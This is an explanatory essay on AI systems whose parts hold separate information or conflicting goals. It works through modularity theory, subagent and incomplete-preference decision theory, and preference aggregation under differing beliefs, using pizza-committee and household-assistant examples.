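# AI systems whose parts hold separate knowledge and conflicting goals

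## What is a partitioned AI system, and how does it differ from a single model?

A partitioned AI system has at least two parts that jointly produce its behaviour and that differ in the information they can use, the goals they pursue, or both. A monolithic model, by contrast, is a single neural network trained as a whole on one overall objective, with no internal boundary designed to block information. The models behind familiar chatbots are fairly close to monolithic. Some researchers expect that later systems will not be, and that a system whose parts have different knowledge and goals would need different methods of study and control.

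An AI system is partitioned only if some part lacks information that another part can use, or some part pursues a goal that another part does not. Having components is not enough, since every program has subroutines and every neural network has layers. The two conditions are separate, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

A household assistant might have two parts, a planner and a guardian. The planner reads the family calendar and scores plans by how well they fit the family's wishes and appointments. The guardian reads the grandfather's medical file and scores plans by how little they endanger his health. The calendar lists a week in a mountain hotel in March, already half paid for, and the medical file lists a heart operation in February. The planner proposes confirming the booking, while the guardian proposes cancelling it. The family don't know that the assistant has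 separate parts, and they expect a single message from it.

### How a language model learns and runs

Most systems in this debate contain a large language model, so "monolithic" has a definite meaning only in terms of how such a model works.

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that might come next. Its lasting knowledge sits in a very long list of numbers, the weights, and training is the process that sets them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor per token:

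$$P(\text{text})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(w_k\mid w_{<k})$$

The $k$-th of the text's $n$ tokens is $w_k$, and $w_{<k}$ stands for all the tokens before it.

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the texts in a large collection as probable as possible. The training program takes the negative logarithm of the product of the token probabilities, which turns it into a sum of penalties, one for each token. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; at 0.01 it is about 4.6. The total, usually averaged over the tokens, is the loss. For each weight, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch of text. Every weight is adjusted to lower this same loss, so no layer has a target of its own.

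Developers then train the same network further on other objectives, such as a score that rewards helpful answers and penalises harmful ones. The score may combine several terms, which may conflict, but each update still pushes the network towards a better value of a single total.

When people use the model, the weights stay fixed. What varies is the context window, the text that the model can read while it produces its next token: instructions, the user's question, any documents that someone has pasted in, and the answer so far. The model turns each token into a vector, which then passes up through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step from one layer to the next as

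$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{FFN}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. The first added term comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and the second comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs all the layers again. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position, so each token's vector receives 64 additions, two per layer.

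The stream makes the design monolithic. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared communication channel, with each component reading from it, computing something and adding the result back. The designer puts no barrier between one layer and the layers above it. A position can read earlier positions but not later ones, so the last position, where the next token comes from, has access to the entire input.

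Even when every component can access a shared channel, each may use only part of it. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of how layers pass information to one another, found that models write certain features into small subspaces of the residual stream, from which later layers read them. Training can therefore create narrow routes between layers that the designer did not specify, so "monolithic" describes a model's design and not necessarily its structure after training.

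Components of a monolithic model can also work against each other. An attention sublayer contains many attention heads, which run in parallel and add their results to the residual stream. *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes language models' mistakes with balanced parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. This kind of competition doesn't require any head to pursue a goal, because it occurs when one contribution outweighs another.

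### Modules, subagents and the rule between them

A module is a part of a system with its own function, whether or not it has goals. A subagent is a part that selects actions or outputs for their effect on some goal. The attention heads in the parentheses example are modules at most. The planner in the household assistant is a subagent if it searches for plans that satisfy the family's wishes, so that it would select a different plan if those wishes, or what it takes to fulfil them, changed. If it merely copies calendar entries into a booking form, then whatever its developer named it, it is only a module.

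A part's knowledge access is the stored or computed information it can use for a given task. This access can vary by task. The guardian might be able to use a blood-pressure reading to rank trips but have no way to put the reading into a sentence for the family.

Two parts have a goal conflict when they favour different actions because they pursue different ends, not merely because they estimate the facts differently. The household quarrel could have either cause, and giving each part the other's file would show which. If the planner reads about the operation and drops the trip, the two parts had the same goal but different information. If the planner has the full medical file and still ranks the mountain week first, because it gives more weight to avoiding a cancelled holiday than to avoiding a moderate risk to the grandfather, their goals conflict, and sharing more information may not resolve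 the conflict.

The system then needs a rule for turning the two proposals into one action. This rule, called arbitration, can matter as much as the parts do. Suppose the assistant has three options and the parts score them as follows.

| Option | Planner | Guardian | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week in the mountains | 6 | −8 | −2 |
| Two days at a nearby lake | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

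If the system adds the scores, the family goes to the lake. If the guardian can veto anything it scores below zero, they stay at home. A vote ends in a one-to-one tie, so the system needs another way to decide. If the parts bargain and the family stays at home when talks fail, the guardian has no reason to accept the lake at −1, but it might accept if the planner added a medical check-up before departure that raised the guardian's score above zero. Adding the scores also assumes that the planner's 6 and the guardian's −8 are on the same scale, which nothing in either part guarantees.

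### Two questions and four cases

Do the parts have different information? Do they have different goals? The answers are independent, which gives four cases.

| | Same goals, or none of their own | Different goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Same information** | A calculator module in a spreadsheet | Two drives that read the same senses |
| **Different information** | Two departments with separate files and one aim | Two negotiators with private files and opposed aims |

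The calculator reads the same cells as every other function in the spreadsheet and has no goal of its own, so it is a module and the spreadsheet is not partitioned. The other three cases are partitioned systems of quite different kinds.

A firm's purchasing department and warehouse both exist to get orders out on time, but they may disagree about whether to buy more screws because purchasing has the price list and the warehouse has the stock count. Merging their files should end the disagreement. When an antelope at a waterhole sees a lion, its thirst and fear respond to the same sight, so there is no separate information to merge, but thirst pushes it to drink and fear pushes it to run. The buyer and seller of a house can be seen as one system that produces a price. Each has a private limit, and the buyer wants a lower price while the seller wants a higher one. Sharing those limits would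 probably change the deal, but their aims would still conflict.

The household assistant as first described belongs with the negotiators, although its parts' aims are only partly opposed. If a developer let both parts read both files, it would become a case of two drives. If the developer instead kept the files separate but scored both parts by the family's overall welfare, it would become a case of two departments. Real systems will often fall between these categories, because parts can have partial access to each other's information and partly agree on goals.

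### Where a boundary can lie

A single network's weights can be partitioned. The developer would train the medical facts into one block of weights and arrange the connections so that the planner cannot read that block's output. An ordinary transformer is not partitioned this way, because everything passes through the common stream. A mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, does divide its weights, but that division does not necessarily separate knowledge or goals.

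A developer can also separate the parts by context, running the same model twice with the calendar in one context window and the medical file in the other, and giving each copy its own instructions. The copies have the same knowledge and tendencies from training. They differ only in the text in their context windows, and a single message quoting the medical file to the other copy would undo the separation. Multi-agent systems are systems in which several model instances, each with its own context window, exchange messages to do one task.

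Finally, the planner and the guardian can be separately trained models. They can then differ in lasting knowledge as well as in current text, and in goals if their developers trained them on different objectives. Deep differences are easiest to create this way, but separate training does not ensure them. Two companies that use much the same training text and scoring may produce models that agree on nearly everything. None of the three boundaries by itself determines whether the parts' goals differ.

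### Fodor on access, Minsky on goals

Both questions are older than language models. The classic account of parts with restricted information is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which argues that many fundamentally different mechanisms produce mental life and that observable behaviour results from their interaction. Fodor expressly limited the book to the psychology of cognitive processes, which is one reason it contains little about conflicting goals.

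Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, compared a module to a special-purpose computer with a "proprietary database". The module's operations can use only that database and the current sensory input, and at least some information that other mental processes can use is not available to it. Fodor called this encapsulation and gave the blink reflex as an example. You may be certain that your old friend would never poke you in the eye, but if he jabs a finger near it fast enough, you blink, because the reflex has no access to what you know about him.

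Fodor argued that a system can be encapsulated without being as simple as a reflex. Perception makes elaborate inferences that require background information, but they need not have access to everything a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. Fodor thought this made it likely that perception uses only some of a person's background knowledge. He held that thinking and problem-solving are not encapsulated in this way, because almost anything a person knows may be relevant to what else they should believe.

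The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) distinguishes two restrictions on information flow. Encapsulation restricts what gets into a mechanism, and limited central accessibility restricts what gets out. Because of the second restriction, a listener understands a sentence but cannot report the intermediate steps by which the brain worked out its meaning. An AI system can have either restriction alone. For example, the guardian could be unable to read the calendar while the planner reads the whole medical file.

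Critics dispute how encapsulated perception is. When people see one flash together with two beeps, they report two flashes, and no single specialised system plausibly handles both sight and sound. Later theorists also defined "module" more loosely. Fodor held that a module has no access to outside information, while Peter Carruthers required only that it lack access to some, and Barrett and Kurzban count any functionally specialised mechanism as a module. The looser usage is common in AI, so one can infer little about what information a system's parts can access from the fact that it has modules.

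Fodor's modules work independently of what the organism wants as well as what it believes, so wishing an illusion away does not help. He argued that this serves the whole animal: "Prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals." The modules hold separate information but do not have competing goals, since they supply thought with a picture of the world and do not favor any particular action.

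In the prologue to *The Society of Mind* (1986), quoted in Durusau's *The Society of the Mind* (2013), AI research founder Marvin Minsky proposed to build a mind from many small processes, "each mindless by itself", which he called agents. The section *Conflict* describes a child playing with blocks. An agent called Builder would make the tower taller, and another, Wrecker, would knock it down. If they conflict over whether the tower is high enough, this weakens their common superior, Play-with-Blocks, against its rivals Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. If the conflict lasts, it also weakens Play itself, until Eat or Sleep takes over. MIT's *Glossary of Terms* gives the book's name for this as the Principle of Non-Compromise. It is an odd form of arbitration because neither agent wins a long conflict.

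Minsky used the same principle where the parts disagree about facts. In Minsky (1988), *Papert's Principle*, the task is to judge which of two quantities is more. An administrator reports "more" when the agent Tall is active and "less" when the agent Thin is active. When both are active, it reports nothing and leaves the decision to other agencies. Tall and Thin measure different things but have no conflicting goals. Finding an administrator between two disagreeing parts therefore doesn't show whether the parts have conflicting goals or just conflicting readings.

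Minsky was less strict than Fodor about access and did not make encapsulation a general rule, but he did allow for parts that work together without understanding one another. The glossary describes a "B-brain", which connects only to another part of the same brain and can supervise that part without understanding how it works or what problem it is working on. In *The World of Blocks*, he observed that Builder seems from the outside to know how to build towers, but inside it has only switches that turn each other on and off.

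That observation also applies to goals. If Builder is a handful of switches, it is doubtful that it selects actions for their effect on a goal, and so doubtful that it is a subagent. Minsky's answer about Builder's knowledge was that it depends on how you look at it. An engineer who has to predict what a system will do needs a more definite answer, which formal tests for agency try to provide.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, applies the idea to present-day AI and calls it hierarchical agency. He treats a collection of parts as an agent when describing it in terms of beliefs and goals helps predict what it does. He is interested in systems where this is true of both the whole and its parts, as with a corporation and its departments. He suggests that a trained AI can be thought of as composed of "smaller AIs", one of which tracks helpfulness to the user and another harmlessness. He leaves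 open whether such a part "cares" about helpful answers or merely "predicts" them, and he offers the picture as a way of thinking, without measurements to support it. Few people work on questions like these. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, which lists Kulveit among others, estimates that its area has the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers.

A commenter on Kulveit's post argued that a composite of agents is a very poor model of a single human mind, and that the idea has always been more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter said the same would be true of the first generally capable AI systems, which will have separate components with different capabilities and tendencies, none of them much like an agent. If so, the planner and the guardian are two modules with different tendencies, and calling them subagents doesn't help predict where the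 family will spend its week in March.

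## Do conflicting goals inside a system make it behave differently from one agent?

Whether conflicting goals make a system behave differently from a single agent depends on the arbitration rule. If the household assistant adds its parts' scores, it chooses exactly as a single agent would if it valued each option at the total. But if each part can block any change of plan, the assistant keeps whatever booking it already has, because every change makes either the planner or the guardian worse off.

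### What one utility function requires

A utility function gives every outcome a number, and an agent maximises it by picking the available outcome with the highest number. For a finite list of outcomes, such a function exists exactly when the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the agent likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, it also likes x at least as much as z.

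An expected-utility maximiser evaluates a gamble by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An agent must meet further conditions to fit this description. If it prefers x to y, it must prefer a coin toss between x and z to one between y and z. It also can't treat any outcome as infinitely better than another.

Conflict between a system's parts can easily make its preferences intransitive, even when each part's own preferences are transitive. Suppose three subagents choose pizzas by majority vote. The first ranks mushroom over pepperoni over anchovy, the second ranks pepperoni over anchovy over mushroom, and the third ranks anchovy over mushroom over pepperoni. Two of the three prefer mushroom to pepperoni, two prefer anchovy to mushroom, and two prefer pepperoni to anchovy. If the system starts with pepperoni, it will pay a penny to swap it for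 mushroom, another to swap that for anchovy, and a third to get the pepperoni back. It then has the same pizza and three fewer pennies. Philosophers call such a sequence of trades a money pump.

According to a family of results known as coherence theorems, any system either maximises some utility function or wastes resources. If that were true, any process that selects against waste, such as market competition, would tend to produce systems that behave like single agents, however many parts they had.

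### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the theorems don't account for systems that have incomplete preferences but still can't be exploited. For some pairs of options, such a system neither prefers one nor is indifferent. His example is a committee that chooses pizza toppings and changes them only if every member agrees.

Let the committee consist of a pepperoni fan and a mushroom fan, who value three pizzas as follows.

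| | Pepperoni fan | Mushroom fan |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 1 |

The committee accepts a swap if it raises at least one member's score and lowers neither. It will trade plain for mushroom, which raises the scores from (0, 0) to (1, 2), and it will also trade plain for pepperoni. It won't trade either topping back for plain. If it holds mushroom and someone offers pepperoni, the mushroom fan vetoes the swap because their score would fall from 2 to 1. The pepperoni fan likewise vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom. So the committee keeps whichever topping it got first. Nobody can drain its money by charging it for a series of swaps that ends where it began, because every swap it accepts raises a score and lowers none.

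With only these three pizzas, though, an agent with a single utility function can make the same choices as the committee. The function assigns 0 to plain and 1 each to mushroom and pepperoni, and the agent swaps only for a strict gain. Wentworth's original claim that no utility function fits depends on assuming that an indifferent agent would swap freely in both directions.

A fourth pizza rules out every scale. Both members think garlic improves a mushroom pizza, and they value garlic mushroom at (1.5, 2.5). The committee will swap mushroom for garlic mushroom, but it won't swap pepperoni for garlic mushroom, because the pepperoni fan would drop from 2 to 1.5. Nor will it make the reverse swap, which would cost the mushroom fan 1.5 points. A single scale $u$ would have to satisfy

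$$u(\text{pepperoni})=u(\text{mushroom}),\quad u(\text{pepperoni})=u(\text{garlic mushroom}),\quad u(\text{garlic mushroom})>u(\text{mushroom})$$

which is impossible. Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), call this pattern strong incompleteness: the system prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. They also argue that nothing else stands in the way of a utility function. Without strong incompleteness, the options fall into groups of equals, and the groups line up in a single order.

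Wentworth says the number of subagents a set of preferences requires is its order dimension, a term from mathematics. This is the smallest number of scales that reproduces the preferences when the system prefers one option to another only if at least one scale ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. The preferences over the four pizzas need two scales. If a diner can combine mushroom, pepperoni and olives in any way, always welcomes an extra topping and never gives one up for another, the diner's preferences need three scales, one per topping. The order dimension is always finite when there are finitely many options, but it may be infinite when there are infinitely many. It doesn't count the members of an actual committee, so fifty pepperoni fans and fifty mushroom fans with the scores above would still give an order dimension of two.

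Wentworth proved nothing about gambles and called the extension to uncertainty a wide-open problem. Decision theory answers part of it. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* takes a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and drops completeness. A convex set of expected utilities, one that contains every weighted average of its members, then replaces the single expected utility. The system prefers one gamble to another when all members of the set agree, so it again behaves like a committee that decides unanimously.

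Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. If a market has a cautious trader and a bold one, and risky shares do well early on, the bold trader ends up with most of the money. The market as a whole then holds a different portfolio than it would if those shares had done badly, and this can be true even if prices end up the same. The distribution of wealth is a hidden state, and the market has no preference between distributions because no trader gives money away to change it.

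The same treatment works for any preference that depends on history. A traveller who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia, looks inconsistent. The inconsistency goes away if "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" count as two different states.

The market example has weaker support than the pizza one. Wentworth presented it as an established result in economics, but a commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* searched the literature with Ryan Kidd and found no general proof that a market lacks a coherent utility function.

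### Why the committee might sign a contract

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind, after Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, persuaded him that he had left out contracts. Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) retells one of their exchanges. In the resulting argument, Wentworth and Lorell concede that nobody can drain a veto committee of money, but argue that it misses gains both members would welcome.

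Suppose the committee starts with mushroom. It can swap mushroom for pepperoni and then pepperoni for garlic mushroom, but it can't swap mushroom directly for garlic mushroom. Decision theorists call this a single-sweetening case because the last option is a slightly better version of the first. The mushroom fan vetoes the first swap, so the committee stays at (1, 2) even though (1.5, 2.5) is two swaps away. Allowing the first swap just once wouldn't help the mushroom fan, because the pepperoni fan would then veto the second.

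A contract solves this if the mushroom fan promises to let the first swap through and the pepperoni fan promises to let the second through. Each ends up half a point better off. The committee's choices now all follow a single ranking, which it did not have before the contract. From lowest to highest, the ranking is plain, mushroom, pepperoni and garlic mushroom.

That contract works because both swaps are certain to be available. If one swap is offered more often than the other, a simple exchange of promises can leave one member worse off. Suppose that over a hundred evenings, the committee starts with mushroom on fifty and pepperoni on the other fifty. Someone offers pepperoni on ten of the mushroom evenings and garlic mushroom on forty of the pepperoni evenings. The table gives the expected number of evenings that end with each pizza, and each member's average score.

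| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Garlic mushroom | Pepperoni fan | Mushroom fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both give them up | 40 | 20 | 40 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Pepperoni fan gives up the veto with probability ¼ | 40 | 50 | 10 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

The pepperoni fan would refuse the contract in the middle row, so Wentworth and Lorell randomise it. When the members sign, the mushroom fan definitely gives up the relevant veto, and a random draw decides whether the pepperoni fan does too. If the chance of that is one in four, the expected number of pepperoni evenings stays at fifty and ten mushroom pizzas become garlic mushroom, so both members gain. Whichever way the draw goes, the committee's choices then fit a single scale of preference, with garlic mushroom either above pepperoni or level with it.

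Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. As long as any remain, the subagents have a reason to sign another contract, and when none remain, the committee is a utility maximiser. They offer this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof. It assumes that the subagents agree about which offers are likely, and that the subagents look ahead when they sign contracts but consider only the next swap when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this combination is odd, and suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process might do the looking ahead instead.

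Commenters on the post raised further difficulties. Contracts take resources to make. Bargainers with private information can't always reach a deal that would benefit them both, which economists call the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Some steps are also irreversible. The committee can get from mushroom to garlic mushroom through pepperoni because it can trade the pepperoni away again, but it couldn't promise that second trade if the middle step were somebody's death.

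### Does the loss come from the preferences or from the veto?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to design AI systems that let people shut them down, so the contract argument threatened his proposal. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, he agreed that the veto committee does badly in the single-sweetening case. He blamed its decision rule, which he called a myopic veto rule because it compares each offer only with what the agent currently holds.

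Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, compares whole sequences of trades. The agent rules out any sequence if another available one ends at least as well on every scale and better on at least one, then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. In the single-sweetening case, it can end with mushroom at (1, 2), pepperoni at (2, 1) or garlic mushroom at (1.5, 2.5). Garlic mushroom beats mushroom on both scales, so the agent makes the first swap. It may then stop at pepperoni or go on to garlic mushroom. Either way it avoids the loss, and it still has no preference between pepperoni and garlic mushroom.

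The Caprice Rule also handles the opposite case, in which the agent can swap mushroom for pepperoni and then pepperoni for a stale mushroom pizza at (0.5, 1.5). An agent that swaps freely whenever it has no preference might end up with the stale pizza, but one that follows the rule won't, because the fresh mushroom pizza it started with is better on both scales.

Thornley then argued against the view that agents will complete their own preferences. An agent that foresees the later trades can follow the Caprice Rule and lose nothing. An agent that doesn't foresee them may lose out, but it won't know that it has, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley accepted that completing preferences can help when a far-sighted designer sets them for a short-sighted agent.

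He added that it won't always help even then. Suppose that on half of all evenings garlic mushroom is available only through pepperoni, and on the other half garlic pepperoni is available only through mushroom. A short-sighted agent picks mushroom with probability $p$ and misses an improvement with probability

$$0.5\,p+0.5\,(1-p)=0.5$$

whatever $p$ is. Committing it to one topping in advance changes nothing. The designer gains only if some opportunities are more common than others, as they usually are.

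Wentworth replied that agents can look ahead and still not know which trades they will get. He thought this problem was easy to miss in small decision trees, which give most possible trades zero probability. Thornley answered by treating the unknown trade as a gamble. If the agent trades mushroom for pepperoni, and there is an even chance that it can later swap the pepperoni for garlic mushroom and would do so, the first trade has an expected score of (1.75, 1.75). Keeping mushroom scores (1, 2). Each option is better on one scale, so the agent can keep its mushroom without breaking the rule.

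Another commenter objected that keeping mushroom still looks like a mistake. If the later offer comes, the agent would have done better by swapping, and if it doesn't, the agent holds a pizza that it doesn't rank below mushroom. Thornley showed that this reasoning leads in a circle. By the same principle:

- pepperoni beats a coin toss between stale pepperoni and garlic mushroom;
- that coin toss beats mushroom;
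- mushroom beats a coin toss between stale mushroom and garlic pepperoni;
- that coin toss beats pepperoni.

An agent that accepted the principle would have the cyclic preferences that make money pumps possible, so Thornley had good reason to reject it.

### A proof, and a dispute about what it proves

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives this side of the argument a formal basis by proposing a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent lists the plans it currently finds acceptable, removes any that was strictly worse at an earlier point than another plan on the list, and picks any of the rest. An agent that follows this rule and plans by working backwards from the end of the decision tree never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof covers both certain and uncertain outcomes, and the rule never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

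Under such a rule, each choice might still close off a few options until the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. The post calls this trammelling. It argues informally that trammelling doesn't happen in decision trees that the agent fully understands, and it proves theorems about trees that turn out to be longer than the agent realised. In these longer trees, no trammelling occurs if the extra branches contain no new options. If they do contain new options, the agent can still choose between at least as many options as there are separate classes of comparable options. For example, mushroom and garlic mushroom pizza form one class, and pepperoni and garlic pepperoni form another, so the agent can face any number of choices and still be free to pick either garlic pizza. The theorems assume that the unforeseen branches involve no chance events.

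Wentworth was not convinced, because the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. In his view, the rule just does all the trammelling at once. The post's answer is that observers should not confuse what an agent happened to choose with what it had to choose. A mule that can't compare hay with water might arbitrarily pick the hay. Once it starts walking, observers can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred the hay.

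A mathematical result partly supports Wentworth's view. If an agent can randomise between plans, any plan that no other plan beats on every scale maximises some weighted sum of the scales. An observer who watches one such plan from start to finish can therefore always find a single utility function that the plan maximises.

Repeated choices from different menus can distinguish an agent with incomplete preferences from one with complete preferences. The formal result's author explained how in a reply to another commenter. If an agent is repeatedly offered mushroom, garlic mushroom and pepperoni, and sometimes picks garlic mushroom and sometimes pepperoni, an observer who assumes complete preferences must conclude that it values those two equally. The agent is then repeatedly offered garlic mushroom, pepperoni and garlic pepperoni. If it did value garlic mushroom and pepperoni equally, it would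 pick garlic pepperoni every time, because garlic pepperoni is better than pepperoni. An agent with incomplete preferences will sometimes pick garlic mushroom. Thornley is therefore right about the pattern over many runs, although Wentworth is right about any single run.

Wentworth's 2019 claim that a system can be unexploitable without maximising a utility function still holds, and neither side disputes it. His claim that a veto committee wastes nothing fails in the single-sweetening case. The later, stronger claim that only a utility maximiser can avoid waste is false in general, because other decision rules avoid it too. But the contract argument still applies to subagents that really have vetoes, can make binding deals and expect the same offers, and these subagents have a reason to become more like one agent. Without such deals, their conflict makes the system keep whatever it has and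 turn down sequences of trades that would benefit every part.

### Representation and mechanism

*Why Subagents?* suggests that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee, and that this gives a theoretical basis for the idea that people contain competing inner agents. The mathematics shows only that if a system's preferences have a certain pattern, a committee could have produced them. Wentworth treated whether people actually contain such agents as an empirical question. He bet that an AI that scanned all the connections in a human brain and worked out what the brain was optimising would find several optimisers negotiating with one another. Settling that bet would require studying the brain's mechanism.

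A very simple program can accept and refuse the same swaps as the two fans on the pizza committee. It stores a pair of numbers for each pizza and refuses any swap that lowers either number. No part of it selects actions for their effect on a goal, so by the usual definition it has no subagents. The theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* don't require subagents either. They apply to one agent with one incomplete set of preferences.

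Finding that a system maximises one utility function also doesn't show that its parts agree. Two real subagents that have signed Wentworth and Lorell's contract trade exactly like one agent with a single utility function. The household assistant's planner and guardian also act exactly like one agent when the assistant adds their scores together.

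## What changes when the parts also hold different information?

Treating the sum of the household assistant's scores as one agent's values assumes that the planner and the guardian agree on how likely each outcome is. If each reads only its own file, each will have its own estimate of how likely a relapse or a cancelled tour is. If the assistant then chooses by a fixed sum, it can pick the option that both parts rate as worse.

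### Shared beliefs and a fixed sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved the basic result for shared beliefs in 1955. He assumed that every member of a group maximises expected utility, that the group as a whole does too, and that the group obeys the Pareto principle: if all its members prefer one option to another, so does the group. The group's evaluation must then be utilitarian, as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises the theorem. For two parts, this means that the system's utility is a weighted sum of theirs:

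$$U = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$$

It is easy to see that such a sum respects unanimity. When both parts use the same probabilities, the expected value of the sum is the sum of the expected values:

$$\mathbb{E}[w_1U_1+w_2U_2]=w_1\,\mathbb{E}[U_1]+w_2\,\mathbb{E}[U_2]$$

If both parts expect more from one option than from another, that option therefore has the higher total. Harsanyi's harder step was to show that no other kind of utility function works. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so it applies both to an assistant that gives most weight to holidays and to one that gives most weight to the grandfather's heart.

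### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Suppose the parts score their options from 0 to 30. The planner gives the mountain week 30 and staying at home 0, the guardian does the reverse, and both give two days at the lake 20. A tour operator offers the mountain week but will cancel it if fewer than twenty people sign up, in which case the family stays at home. The planner is 90% sure that the tour will fill up, and the guardian is 90% sure that it won't. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from booking the tour, against 20 from the lake. So both propose the tour, the planner because it expects the family to go to the mountains and the guardian because it expects them to stay at home.

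Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. His example is a bridge from a poor, traditional country to a fast-growing neighbour. Some inhabitants want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and people to end it. Others treasure it and expect only a little extra traffic and convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outsider no reason to build it.

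Parts can agree on an arbitration rule in the same way. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both welcome a two-thirds voting rule, because each side believes more than two-thirds of voters share its view.

Now let the assistant try to handle the tour as a single expected-utility maximiser. It gives the tour a probability $p$ of filling up, and it gives the planner's utility a weight $w$ and the guardian's a weight $1-w$. Booking the tour is then worth

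$$30\,[\,p\,w+(1-p)(1-w)\,]$$

With equal weights this comes to 15 whatever $p$ is, so the assistant chooses the lake against the wishes of both parts.

Unequal weights help, but only if they become extreme. If the lake's value rises to 26 for each part, both still prefer the tour. But an assistant that adopts the planner's probability of 0.9 will then book the tour only if the planner's weight is above 0.958. With the lake at 26.9, that weight must be above 0.995. Using a probability between the two parts' estimates makes things worse. To respect every agreement of this kind, the assistant has to adopt both the beliefs and utilities of one part and ignore the other part.

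Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979 and Mongin in the 1990s proved general versions of this. According to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), they showed that the Pareto principle leads to dictatorship when expected-utility maximisers disagree in their beliefs. In Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), a weak form of the principle implies dictatorship. No rule can satisfy the strong form, which also requires the system to follow one part's preference wherever the other is indifferent. The proofs rely on technical conditions, and Mongin noted that other solutions may exist without them.

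A designer can respond by dropping either the Pareto principle or the fixed sum. Mongin favoured restricting or dropping the principle, since the conflict comes from requiring the system to honour spurious agreements as well as real ones.

### Critch's shifting weights

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), AI researcher Andrew Critch keeps the Pareto principle but drops the fixed weights. He considers two players who build a machine to act for both of them. The machine follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each sequence of observations it might have made so far. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other, where each player judges by their own beliefs.

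Before the machine starts, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the two players' expected utilities. Each player's expectation is itself a sum over the things the machine might observe, and each term includes the probability that the player gives to that observation. Once the machine has observed $o$, it should therefore maximise

$$w_1P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1\mid o]+w_2P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2\mid o]$$

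The machine uses each player's own beliefs to judge what would be good for that player. It also multiplies each player's weight by the probability that player had assigned to what the machine observed.

Suppose both players start with a weight of 0.5, and the machine observes something to which the first gave a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3. Multiplying each player's weight by their probability gives 0.45 and 0.15. Dividing each product by their total, 0.6, gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the same thing happens again, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Players with the same beliefs always give the same probabilities, so their relative weights never change, and Harsanyi's fixed sum is therefore a special case.

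In Critch's own example, which uses the same numbers as the tour, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, and half a cake is worth 20. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 27, more than the 20 they would get from sharing. A robot with fixed weights can't do this. Whatever the colour, it gives everything to Bob if Alice's weight is below one-third, everything to Alice if it is above two-thirds, and half to each in between. Critch also showed that using the colour to break ties at exactly one-third or two-thirds doesn't solve the problem.

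Neither player cares what colour the cake is. The policy amounts to a bet between them, with their weights in later decisions as the stakes. Control therefore passes to whichever player predicts the machine's observations better, even if those observations are unrelated to what either player wants. If one part of the household assistant assigns a probability of 0.9 to each incoming message and the other assigns 0.3, five messages cut the second part's weight from a half to about 0.4%.

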